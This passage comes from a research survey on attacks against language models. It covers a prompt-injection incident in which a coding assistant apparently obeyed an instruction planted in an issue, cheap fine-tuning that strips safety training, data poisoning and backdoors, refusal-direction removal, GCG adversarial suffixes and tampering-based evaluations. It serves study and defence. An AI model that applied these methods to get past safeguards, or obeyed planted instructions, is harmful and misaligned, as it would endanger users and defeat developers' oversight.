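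The evidence that planted text steered the assistant is strong but circumstantial. The recovered issue contains the instruction, the same model obeyed such instructions in Khan's tests, and between 31 January and 3 February the nightly job failed in a way typical of tampered files. Khan, writing before the altered release, considered the assistant the most obvious way in but not a confirmed one. Bargury reconstructed the sequence from these traces, without a log of what Claude did when it read the issue.

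A jailbreak test of Opus 4.5 would not have revealed the problem, because the planted instruction asked it to install a software package, a routine task for coding agents. Ranking tool output below the user's message might not have helped either, because Cline's software pasted the issue's title into the prompt, where it looked like part of the developer's request. Cline chose a remedy that did not depend on the model. It removed the assistant and plans to limit any future automation of this kind to reading, with no ability to run commands.

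## Fine-tuning attacks: changing the model itself

Unlike the attacks covered so far, a fine-tuning attack changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and businesses use it to teach a general model their own tasks or style. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that it can also undo safety training. A few harmful examples were enough, and even harmless training data could weaken a model's safeguards. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes an early attack of this kind that cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's paid service.

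In the notation used here, the attacker replaces θ with new weights θ′, so every later reply comes from

M(θ′, s, h, u, d)

A safety test of θ therefore describes a model that the attacker no longer uses. The attacker also needs to succeed only once, because a model that has lost its refusals will answer plain questions from then on, whereas someone with a jailbreak prompt has to get past the refusals again for each new request.

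A fine-tuned model will also answer other people's questions if the attacker shares it. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports on a tool that removes refusals by editing weights directly, without fine-tuning. Its creator said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.

The *JailbreakRadar* comparison (Chu et al.) labels some jailbreaks "fine-tuning-based" because the attacker trains a separate model to write the prompts. The target model's weights stay the same, so these are still single-message attacks despite the label.

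### Three ways to reach the weights

| Route | What the attacker controls | What can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training an open-weight model on one's own machines | The data, the method and the length of training | Only what the developer built into the weights before release |
| Using a provider's paid fine-tuning service | The data, and a choice among the methods on offer | The provider's checks on the data, the finished model and its replies |
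| Poisoning someone else's training data | Some of the examples | The checks of a trainer who may not suspect an attack |

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the attacker on a paid service as someone who can upload data and start a training job but has no access to the weights or control over the training process. This is slightly too narrow, because a service may let customers choose between kinds of training, and the choice affects the result. The provider keeps the fine-tuned weights θ′ on its own servers, so unlike the developer of an open-weight model, it can still inspect the model's replies or switch the model off.

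*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack that puts harmful examples into a training set so that the model learns the wrong behaviour. A backdoor is a special case in which the bad behaviour appears only when the input contains a hidden trigger. The victim may be a company that unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data it collected from elsewhere.

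A good backdoor leaves the model's performance on ordinary input unchanged. A jailbreak test that doesn't include the trigger measures only the attack success rate without it, but the danger comes from the higher rate when the trigger is present. The poisoned model could therefore get the same score as a clean one.

The word "poisoning" also covers other attacks. A customer of a fine-tuning service may hide harmful examples among harmless ones to get them past the provider's checks, so the attacker is the person doing the training. Xu and Parhi's survey also puts some attacks that involve no training in the same group as backdoors. One plants false documents in a database that a chatbot searches, which changes d, and another hides instructions in a customised chatbot's prompt, which changes s.

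### Losing safeguards by accident

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes malicious tampering from accidental tampering, where a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its safeguards. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes a defence for paid services, likewise assumes that customers may submit harmful data by accident. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but accidental tampering can leave a model just as unsafe as malicious tampering.

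In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to stop refusing safe questions, as an honest developer might. Its refusal rate on 250 such questions fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, but the attack success rate on harmful requests rose from 11.3% to 87.3%.

The measure of discriminability from the section on system prompts, d′, fell from about 2.6 to about 1.5, if every harmful request that did not draw a harmful reply counts as a refusal. The second figure is rough, since 0.4% of 250 is a single question. Still, the training seems to have made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as more willing to answer.

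Other harmless training does less damage. Hossain and colleagues scored replies with StrongREJECT, which rates how useful a reply is for a harmful request from 0 to 1. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 after training on harmless data and 0.85 after deliberate attacks. The 0.35 is probably higher than a typical developer would see, because the team tried many training configurations and kept the most harmful result that preserved the model's abilities.

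*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on unusual examples with no toxic content can erode safeguards about as much as a deliberate attack.

### Attacks on paid services

In their main experiment, in April 2026, Yoon and colleagues deliberately attacked the four OpenAI models that supported the type of training they wanted to use. They submitted just ten examples, all harmless, which was the minimum the service accepted. They then sent each altered model 300 harmful requests, collected five replies to each and had GPT-5-mini judge them. The success rates below are averages over all attempts. The "before" figures are calculated from the increases that the team reports.

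| Model | Success rate before | Success rate after | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 12% | 59.1% | $1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | about 7% | 70.2% | $1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | about 10% | 54.8% | $0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | about 6% | 81.7% | $0.10 |

The judge agreed with two human reviewers 82.3% and 81.2% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other 76.0% of the time. It was therefore about as reliable as a human reviewer, though people often disagree on this question.

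The altered models could still do difficult work. All four scored at least as well as before on graduate-level science questions, and three of the four did so on school mathematics. They lost between 3 and 10 points on a test of following exact instructions. Earlier attacks with harmless data damaged capabilities far more. Three of them cut GPT-4.1 nano's score on the mathematics test from 82% to about 2%, which left the model of little use to an attacker.

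In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI models, Google's Gemini models on Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon. Their strongest method brought models from all three developers close to the maximum StrongREJECT score. Each fine-tuning job took 1.5 to 4 hours and cost about $50 on average. Of the four OpenAI models they tested for general knowledge, three scored about as well after this kind of attack as before, and GPT-4.1 mini scored worse.

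Murphy and colleagues contrast this with jailbreak prompts, which often make a model more willing to comply but also make its answers worse. This gives attackers one reason to prefer fine-tuning even when a suitable prompt exists.

OpenAI is closing this route. According to its *Deprecations* page, it stopped accepting new customers for self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027. OpenAI gives no reason there. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so anyone who has removed a model's safeguards can keep using that model until then.

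### What a provider can check

The simplest check is to screen the training data for harmful content. When Murphy and colleagues ran their attacks, OpenAI and Amazon screened customers' data and Google's Vertex AI did not. Screening made the attacks harder but did not prevent them.

Screening fine-tuning data finds little when the data are harmless. Yoon and colleagues ran OpenAI's public moderation tool on the data from their own attack and four older ones, and it flagged nothing. They also asked five leading language models to look for malicious intent. The models flagged three of the older attacks between 62% and 100% of the time. Four of the five never flagged the new attack, and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged it 8% of the time.

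OpenAI seems to check for more than its public tool does, because its service consistently blocked one of the older attacks on the GPT-4.1 models. But a check strict enough to catch Yoon and colleagues' attack would also turn away honest customers, because those who want a chatbot that refuses fewer innocent questions might submit much the same data.

Any check that looks at one example at a time has a more basic limit. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) built attacks in which every training example is harmless, and so is every message when the attacker later uses the model. The harmful information lies in a pattern across many of them. Filters that read a conversation one message at a time have the same weakness against multi-turn escalation.

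A provider could also run the ordinary single-message test on θ′ before handing it over. Yoon and colleagues' altered models would stand out, with attack success rates of 55% to 82%, compared with 6% to 12% for the originals. A model with a backdoor might pass, since the testers would not know the trigger.

The provider can also filter the replies. Yoon and colleagues recommend this as a last line of defence, but point out that a filter adds running costs, makes mistakes and leaves the altered model just as likely to comply with harmful requests. Other defences constrain the training or repair the model afterwards. They all require someone trustworthy to control the training, as Hossain and colleagues note, so they don't protect a model that people can download.

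Some attackers use a fine-tuning service without wanting an altered model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses the error figures a service reports during training to improve prompt injections. This is closer to a white-box attack, because the attacker gets information about θ through a side channel.

### What to measure instead of success per message

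An attack success rate describes one model under a given attack, but once the model's weights are released, others can make variants of it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) tells developers to consider a distribution of possible variants, and warns that ordinary tests of inputs and outputs give only a lower bound on the worst case. The released model may have a low attack success rate while a variant that someone makes the next day has a rate near 100%.

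The rate also hides how the attacker's costs work. Suppose an attacker wants harmful answers to n requests. Each call to the model costs c, a jailbreak prompt works with probability p, the altered model complies with probability p′, and the training costs F. The expected costs are:

cost with a jailbreak = n × c / p

cost with fine-tuning = F + n × c / p′

If c is one cent, p is 5%, p′ is 60% and F is $1.70, the jailbreak costs 20 cents per answer and the altered model less than 2 cents, so fine-tuning is cheaper from the tenth answer onwards. This calculation understates the cost of the jailbreak because it assumes that every request will eventually succeed, and repeated-sampling experiments suggest that some almost never do.

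Researchers therefore report the price of the attack, in money, time or amount of training. They also report how capable the model is afterwards, because the willingness of a broken model is worth little. Hossain and colleagues combine harm and capability in one measure. If θₐ is the model after attack a, H is its StrongREJECT score and U is its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, then

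worst-case harm = maxₐ H(θₐ), counting only attacks where U(θₐ) ≥ 0.9 × U(θ)

Without the condition on U, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B selected one whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. This version agreed to harmful requests but had lost much of the capability that would make its help dangerous.

The team applied the measure to 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. Six of their nine attacks trained the model on harmful data, two trained it on harmless data, and one altered its internal activity without changing the weights. They tried 40 configurations of each attack and kept the most damaging one.

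Every model reached a worst-case score above 0.74. The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller follow-up, Llama 3 8B reached 0.83 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 under the same kind of attack, so the larger model was no better protected. The exact scores depend on the judge, whose verdicts correlated only moderately (0.54 to 0.71) with those of three other safety tests.

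### Testing the worst case before release

None of these figures measures how much an altered model would help someone do harm. OpenAI tried to measure this in August 2025, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticise the usual practice of reporting how often a model refuses unsafe prompts, because it tests only the version the developer releases. They attacked the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, themselves.

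Their imagined attacker has technical skill, good infrastructure and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The team first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% while keeping its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, giving it a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using hacking puzzles.

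On a set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%, so the zero was a misleading measure of what the released model knew.

Overall, though, the altered model did not look like a large step forward. OpenAI compared it with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means a model can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. The two were about equal on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk.

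The cybersecurity training barely helped. The model never completed a simulated network attack without hints, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level set. That many failures might expose an intruder on a live network, but they would not hinder someone looking for flaws in their own copy of a program.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field. The decision to release it also rested on a comparison with what attackers already had:

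marginal risk = harm possible with θ′ − harm possible with the best alternative already available

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably understated what those models could do and overstated what gpt-oss added. But they also used little training data and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

Better testing would not fix one flaw in this comparison. Each release in a series could add only a little risk to the one before, and the later models could still be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

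Their reassurance would also be harder to repeat today, because open-weight models are now closer in capability to the best closed ones. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the Chinese company Moonshot reports that its open-weight Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software from scratch, though it trails the leading closed models overall.

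Defenders benefit from open weights too. OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. To investigate the break-in, Hugging Face used open-weight models because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified the work as an attack. Murphy and colleagues argue that before releasing any model that others can fine-tune, developers should show that it could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed.

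### Building resistance into the weights

Releasing a model would be less risky if its safeguards could survive further training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 defences that aim for this and found two main strategies. Some defences try to make harmful training ineffective. Others let it proceed but try to make the model lose its general abilities in the process, so that it is useless to the attacker.

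One common design shows why such defences are fragile. Let L(θ) be the model's error on safe behaviour and ordinary tasks, so that a low value means a model that is both safe and useful. The developer looks for weights that keep L low even after a limited disturbance δ:

minimise over θ: max L(θ + δ), for δ within a set Δ

This protects the model against changes inside Δ. An attacker who keeps training can push the weights outside Δ, where the developer has no guarantee. Other defences simulate a short attack during training, and a longer attack can defeat them. The developer has to choose a defence before the attacker decides how long to train.

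The team tested this by attacking four open-weight models, each with six defences, at three training speeds. The attacker used no special technique and just kept fine-tuning. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. The smallest rise was only 0.022, so the increase across all 72 runs is less damning than it sounds. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest speed, however, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, almost level with the undefended model's 0.528.

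The results at the highest speed show several different outcomes:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 7B | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr 7B | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 8B | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr 7B | Never above 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

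Vaccine failed outright, since the attacker got a model that was both more harmful and more capable. VAA did better on Qwen3, where the attack left the model scoring roughly at chance on four-option questions. On Zephyr, VAA resisted the attack throughout, but even before the attack the defended model scored well below the undefended model's 0.664 on capability. Few developers would accept that loss. Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between defences mean little.

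Hossain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different set of defences. One called TAR lowered the worst-case score of Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. They also cite a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who found that developers often say their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers report that the best resist several hundred.

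The defences did better against weak attackers. When Hossain and colleagues limited the length of the attack and the share of harmful data, and tuned the defences to match, one called Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3 8B after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, the reduction was only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, no tuned defence kept any model's harmfulness below 0.82. Such methods might help against accidental damage or a poisoner who controls only a few examples, but not against a determined attacker who has the weights.

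### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to limit the dangerous knowledge a model can reveal once attackers have removed its refusals. The developer filters that knowledge out of the text the model first trains on. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing material, which should take more work than making it willing to share what it already knows.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that, in open-weight models that specialise in proteins, filtering the pretraining data weakened the targeted abilities and largely spared others, but the effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. The institute still calls strict filtering one of the most promising safeguards for open-weight models, because undoing it often takes much more computation than undoing safety training.

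Mild filtering of training data may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut, and the two scored about the same on biology. The datasets may be so large that half the text is enough to learn from.

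Filtering also changes only the weights θ, so an attacker's model with tools can still look up a filtered fact through d if that fact is online. Wallace and colleagues gave their altered model a web browser because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on biological risk tests. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the loss of refusals.

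## White-box attacks: using the model's internals

In a white-box attack, someone who can see a model's weights uses them to work out how to get past its refusals, without changing the weights as a fine-tuning attacker would. With the same access, an attacker can also interfere with the model's calculations while it runs. Defenders can use this access to look for attacks or find out how badly a model could fail.

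A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, which a stack of layers revises. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one. A chat window displays only the sampled tokens.

### Grades of access

| What the attacker sees | Usual name | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
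| Replies only | Black-box | The attacker can reword a request and try again |
| Probabilities of the next token | Grey-box | The attacker can tell that a rewording helped even if the model still refuses |
| Gradients | White-box | The attacker can calculate which changes to the input are likely to help |
| Activations | White-box | The attacker can look for internal signals that lead to a refusal |
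| All the weights | White-box | The attacker can compute everything above, run the model privately and alter it |

Seeing the model's output probabilities alone gives an attacker a big advantage. Suppose a rewording raises the chance that a reply opens with agreement from 0.01% to 0.1%. An attacker who sees only replies would still need about 1,000 tries, on average, to get one agreement, but one who sees probabilities can detect the tenfold improvement with a single call.

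Definitions of white-box access vary. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, define it as access to a model's parameters, architecture and gradients, while *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) also counts a partial view of the internals. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues grey-box, but Luo and Han, who call the same attack Adaptive, list it with prompts from white-box methods. Stating which signals the attacker used is therefore more informative than giving the label.

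### Searching for a suffix with gradients

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known white-box jailbreak, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a string of tokens to the end, which usually looks like gibberish. It chooses the string to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request.

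Let x be the whole input, including the suffix, and let y be a compliant opening made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The search looks for the suffix that minimises

L(x) = −log p(y | x)

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × …

Raising the probability of the opening from one in 10,000 to one in two lowers L from about 9.2 to 0.7. The attack targets only the opening because a model tends to continue as it began, much as a cooperative answer early in a conversation makes later ones more likely.

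Zou and colleagues considered tuning the suffix to produce a complete harmful answer, but a request can have many acceptable answers, and a suffix tuned to one of them would not help with other requests. A single word such as "Sure" is too loose a target, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely. They therefore chose an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it.

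The gradient makes the search practical by estimating how L would change if a different token stood at each position in the suffix. The weights stay fixed, whereas the gradients used by GradSafe, the detector described in the section on conversations, show how the weights would have to change. The estimate is rough because the attacker has to swap whole tokens rather than adjust them slightly. The method therefore uses the gradient to shortlist swaps, runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats.

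On the open model Vicuna, the attack produced harmful behaviour for 99 of 100 test requests. On a stricter test that required the model to output a specific harmful string, it succeeded for 88 of 100, compared with 25 for an earlier gradient method. But L only approximates the attacker's goal. A model can open with "Sure" and then refuse or write something useless, so a study still needs a judge to read the rest of the reply.

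### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for what distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones inside a model. They ran 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, on both kinds of instruction and averaged the activations for each. The difference between the two averages is an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions:

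r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

They call r the refusal direction. To test whether it matters, they removed it from the models' activations. If r̂ is the same arrow scaled to length one, removing it from an activation x gives

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but with the direction removed they mostly complied. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

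Arditi and colleagues also showed that an attacker can write the removal permanently into the weights with exactly the same effect. Steering a running model is therefore equivalent to replacing θ with θ′, as fine-tuning does. But it requires no training or examples of harmful answers, and it cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model.

The edited models remained capable. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 79.9% before the edit. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, a test about common falsehoods, where Llama 3 70B lost 2.3 points. Many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

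The refusal direction also helps explain why adversarial suffixes work. In Qwen 1.8B, harmful requests produced a strong signal along this direction, and adding a random suffix left it strong. Adding a working suffix reduced the signal to about the level of a harmless request. The parts of the model that contributed most to the signal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Arditi and colleagues note that they examined only one suffix on one model.

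### What later work changed

Later work supports the idea that refusal depends on a single direction in the sense that removing one direction is enough to stop most safety refusals. But it contradicts the idea that no other direction controls refusal.

Researchers still use the method on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts the direction from Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B and checks it by adding and removing it.

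Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation instead of averaging to search for directions whose removal made a model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. Any blend of a cone's basic directions also controls refusal, though cones with more dimensions contained more directions with weak effects.

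A cone could still reflect a single mechanism, so the team looked for directions where removing one leaves the strength of the others unchanged throughout the model, and found several. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together worked better than removing the original direction. This is good evidence for several mechanisms, though the team optimised every direction towards the same target replies and may have missed others.

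Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including harmful ones, ambiguous ones and ones beyond its abilities. Each set gave a different direction. Typical pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

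Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together whichever direction the team added. This resembles the change in response bias described in the section on system prompts. A defender who strengthens the refusal signal should therefore expect more refusals of harmless requests.

Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals. But the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities, so that direction does not control every kind of refusal.

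Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that recognising harm and refusing are separate inside a model. They asked the model whether harmless instructions, such as a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm. Adding a direction for harmfulness tended to change the answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction left it at no, although the same direction makes a model refuse ordinary requests. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact, so a model can comply with a request that it still represents internally as harmful.

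### The same access in a defender's hands

Defenders can use that leftover signal. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard that reads the harmfulness signal directly. Across several jailbreak methods, it did as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, which reads only the text.

Training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal. A company that sells fine-tuning and hosts the tuned model could therefore still use a detector based on that signal after a customer had trained the refusals away. The detector offers no protection if the weights are downloadable, because an attacker can run the model without it.

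Detectors that use internal signals are not always better than ones that read text. In tests by Hong and colleagues, GradSafe reduced attack success by only 1.3 percentage points. Sheta and colleagues found that its three-message version had an AUC of 0.76 on real chatbot logs, but 0.98 when the harmless conversations were machine-written.

### A suffix found on one model and sent to another

The hardest attack to classify is a suffix that someone finds with the gradients of one model and then sends to a different one. How an attacker finds an attack and how they deliver it are separate questions:

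| Attack | What the attacker needs to find it | What the attacker needs to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix found on the target itself | The target's gradients | One message |
| Transferred suffix | Another model's gradients | One message |
| Removal of the refusal direction | The target's activations | Control of the running model |

A transferred suffix is a single-message attack, because the attacker controls only u and knows nothing about the target's θ. Anyone with an open-weight model and a chat account could try it. The attacker searches for the suffix on their own copy of the open-weight model, so a study that counts calls to the target won't count the search, and the target's provider sees nothing until the message arrives.

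Studies treat these attacks differently. Luo and Han exclude attackers with white-box access but include the transferable prompts that white-box methods produce. Hong and colleagues classify GCG as white-box only, so they run it on five open models but never send its suffixes to the closed ones. Both choices are consistent with the studies' rules, but the Hong study cannot show whether a closed model would resist a transferred suffix.

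Zou and colleagues optimised prompts on two similar open models, Vicuna and Guanoco, and then tested them on other models. They reported in 2023 that the prompts succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude. They suggested that the rates on GPT models might be high because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies.

Luo and Han (2026) ran a more controlled test. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that drew at least one harmful reply in 15 calls.

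| Target | Plain request | GCG suffixes | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 7% | 42% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 15% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 2% | 44% |

The 100% for GCG on Vicuna is a poor measure of transfer, because Vicuna already answered 83% of the plain requests. Luo and Han also generated one of their five GCG suffixes on Vicuna and two on Llama 2, and took the other two from Zou's team, so the Vicuna and Llama 2 rows both show results on models used in the search.

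The suffixes transferred most clearly to GPT-3.5, where they raised the rate by 43 points. The gain was 18 points on Llama 3.1 8B and only 8 on GPT-4o. On Claude Sonnet 4, the suffixes did slightly worse than no attack, though the difference was only three requests.

Four of the five attacks in this group scored between 2% and 5% on Claude, no better than plain requests. Adaptive scored 44%, but it combines a suffix with a prompt template, so the suffix may not be the reason for the higher score.

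Attackers also have better options that need no white-box access at any stage. SequentialBreak, a template that hides the request among other tasks, had a success rate of 98% on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4. It was allowed 36 calls instead of 15, but plain requests with 36 calls reached only 8% and 6%, respectively.

Luo and Han left out the newest closed models partly because attacks on them almost never succeeded in trial runs, so their table covers somewhat older systems. It doesn't show that transferred suffixes are a serious threat to the strongest models, though a new search method could make them one.

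### Testing for the worst case

Evaluators also run white-box attacks on models that no outsider can open up. A test with prompts finds only the failures that its prompts happen to reach:

worst result among the attacks tried ≤ worst result among all possible attacks

There are more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, so nobody can test a model on all of them. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) propose testing models under "tampering", meaning changes to the activations or weights, to provide a safety margin, just as a building must withstand several times its expected load.

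Their main experiment tested whether the results of tampering attacks can predict how a model will do against prompt attacks. They made 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, using eight methods to make it forget hazardous biology. Then they tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering. Two of the tampering attacks altered the model's internal activity, one deleted some of its weights, and three were forms of fine-tuning. They measured success by the rise in the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test.

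Versions that were vulnerable to tampering through altered activity, deleted weights or harmless fine-tuning also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks. The stronger of two harmful fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions.

The UK AI Security Institute then supplied private prompt attacks that most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat these attacks on 60 of the 65 versions. The results of deleting weights and of harmless fine-tuning still predicted which versions would fail, though the correlations were weaker.

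Tampering attacks added useful but modest information. Che and colleagues predicted each version's worst result against prompt attacks from its results against four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when some were tampering attacks. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, rose from about 59% to about 69%.

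The safety margin can also be wide. The most successful forgetting method cut the biology score from 70% to 26%. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, but tampering raised it to 66%. That figure is a realistic warning for an open-weight model, but it may be far above anything an outsider could achieve with a closed one. A developer who treated it as a forecast for a closed model would greatly overestimate the risk from prompts.

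The evidence on jailbreaks is thinner. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but with only nine versions the team found no clear correlation between the success rates of tampering and prompt attacks. Tampering success did correlate well with the success of Cascade, a multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs (unrelated to Luo and Han's Cascade). However, one of the nine versions had been trained to comply with everything, and one outlier can produce much of a correlation among nine points. All the models in both experiments came from Llama 3 8B, so the results may not carry over to larger or differently trained systems.

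Outsiders normally can't read or edit a closed model's weights, so white-box tests give the tester more access than most attackers would have. Hong and colleagues describe privileged attacks, including white-box search and fine-tuning, as "distinct deployment threats, not simply stronger versions of public-API prompting." Che and colleagues describe the tests as a way to estimate what unknown prompts might do, without assuming that a real attacker would have the same access. They also note that weights can leak.

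This disagreement depends on whether a prompt can exploit the weakness that a white-box test exposes. Sometimes it can. For example, Wollschläger and colleagues trained suffixes to suppress one of their independent refusal directions, and the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction inside the model. Fine-tuning is harder to justify as a substitute for prompt attacks, because it can change the model in ways that no message could. Che and colleagues acknowledge that tampering and prompt attacks may work through different mechanisms.

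A white-box test can also understate the risk. Arditi and colleagues compared removing the refusal direction with other attacks on the same 159 requests, using each model's default system prompt unless the column says otherwise:

| Model | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt | GCG suffix for each request | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% | 7.5% |
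| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% | 7.5% |

With the default system prompt, PAIR, which needs only the model's replies, succeeded more often than the weight edit on the two larger models. Without the prompt, the weight edit succeeded on more than 60% of requests on all three models. Anyone who can edit a model's weights can also delete its system prompt, so the results without the prompt describe that attacker better. To estimate the worst case, an evaluator therefore needs to run several kinds of attack, remove the system prompt wherever the attacker could, and take the highest result.

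## The argument for leaving these attacks out, premise by premise

Researchers who test only single messages rarely defend the choice at length. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, simply list poisoned training data and injection through tools among the attacks they do not consider. Others give a reason in a sentence or two. Put together, these reasons make an argument with five premises:

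1. The excluded attacks need different access to the model, and so different tests.
2. Fixing everything except one message lets researchers trace a failure to one cause.
3. Single-message tests cost less and are easier to repeat.
4. Whatever works for an attacker limited to one message also works for attackers with more freedom.
5. Other people are responsible for defending against the other attacks.

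The premises about access, causes and cost are reasons to test single messages separately from other attacks. Only the premises about attackers with more freedom and about other people's responsibilities suggest that a study loses little by leaving those attacks out.

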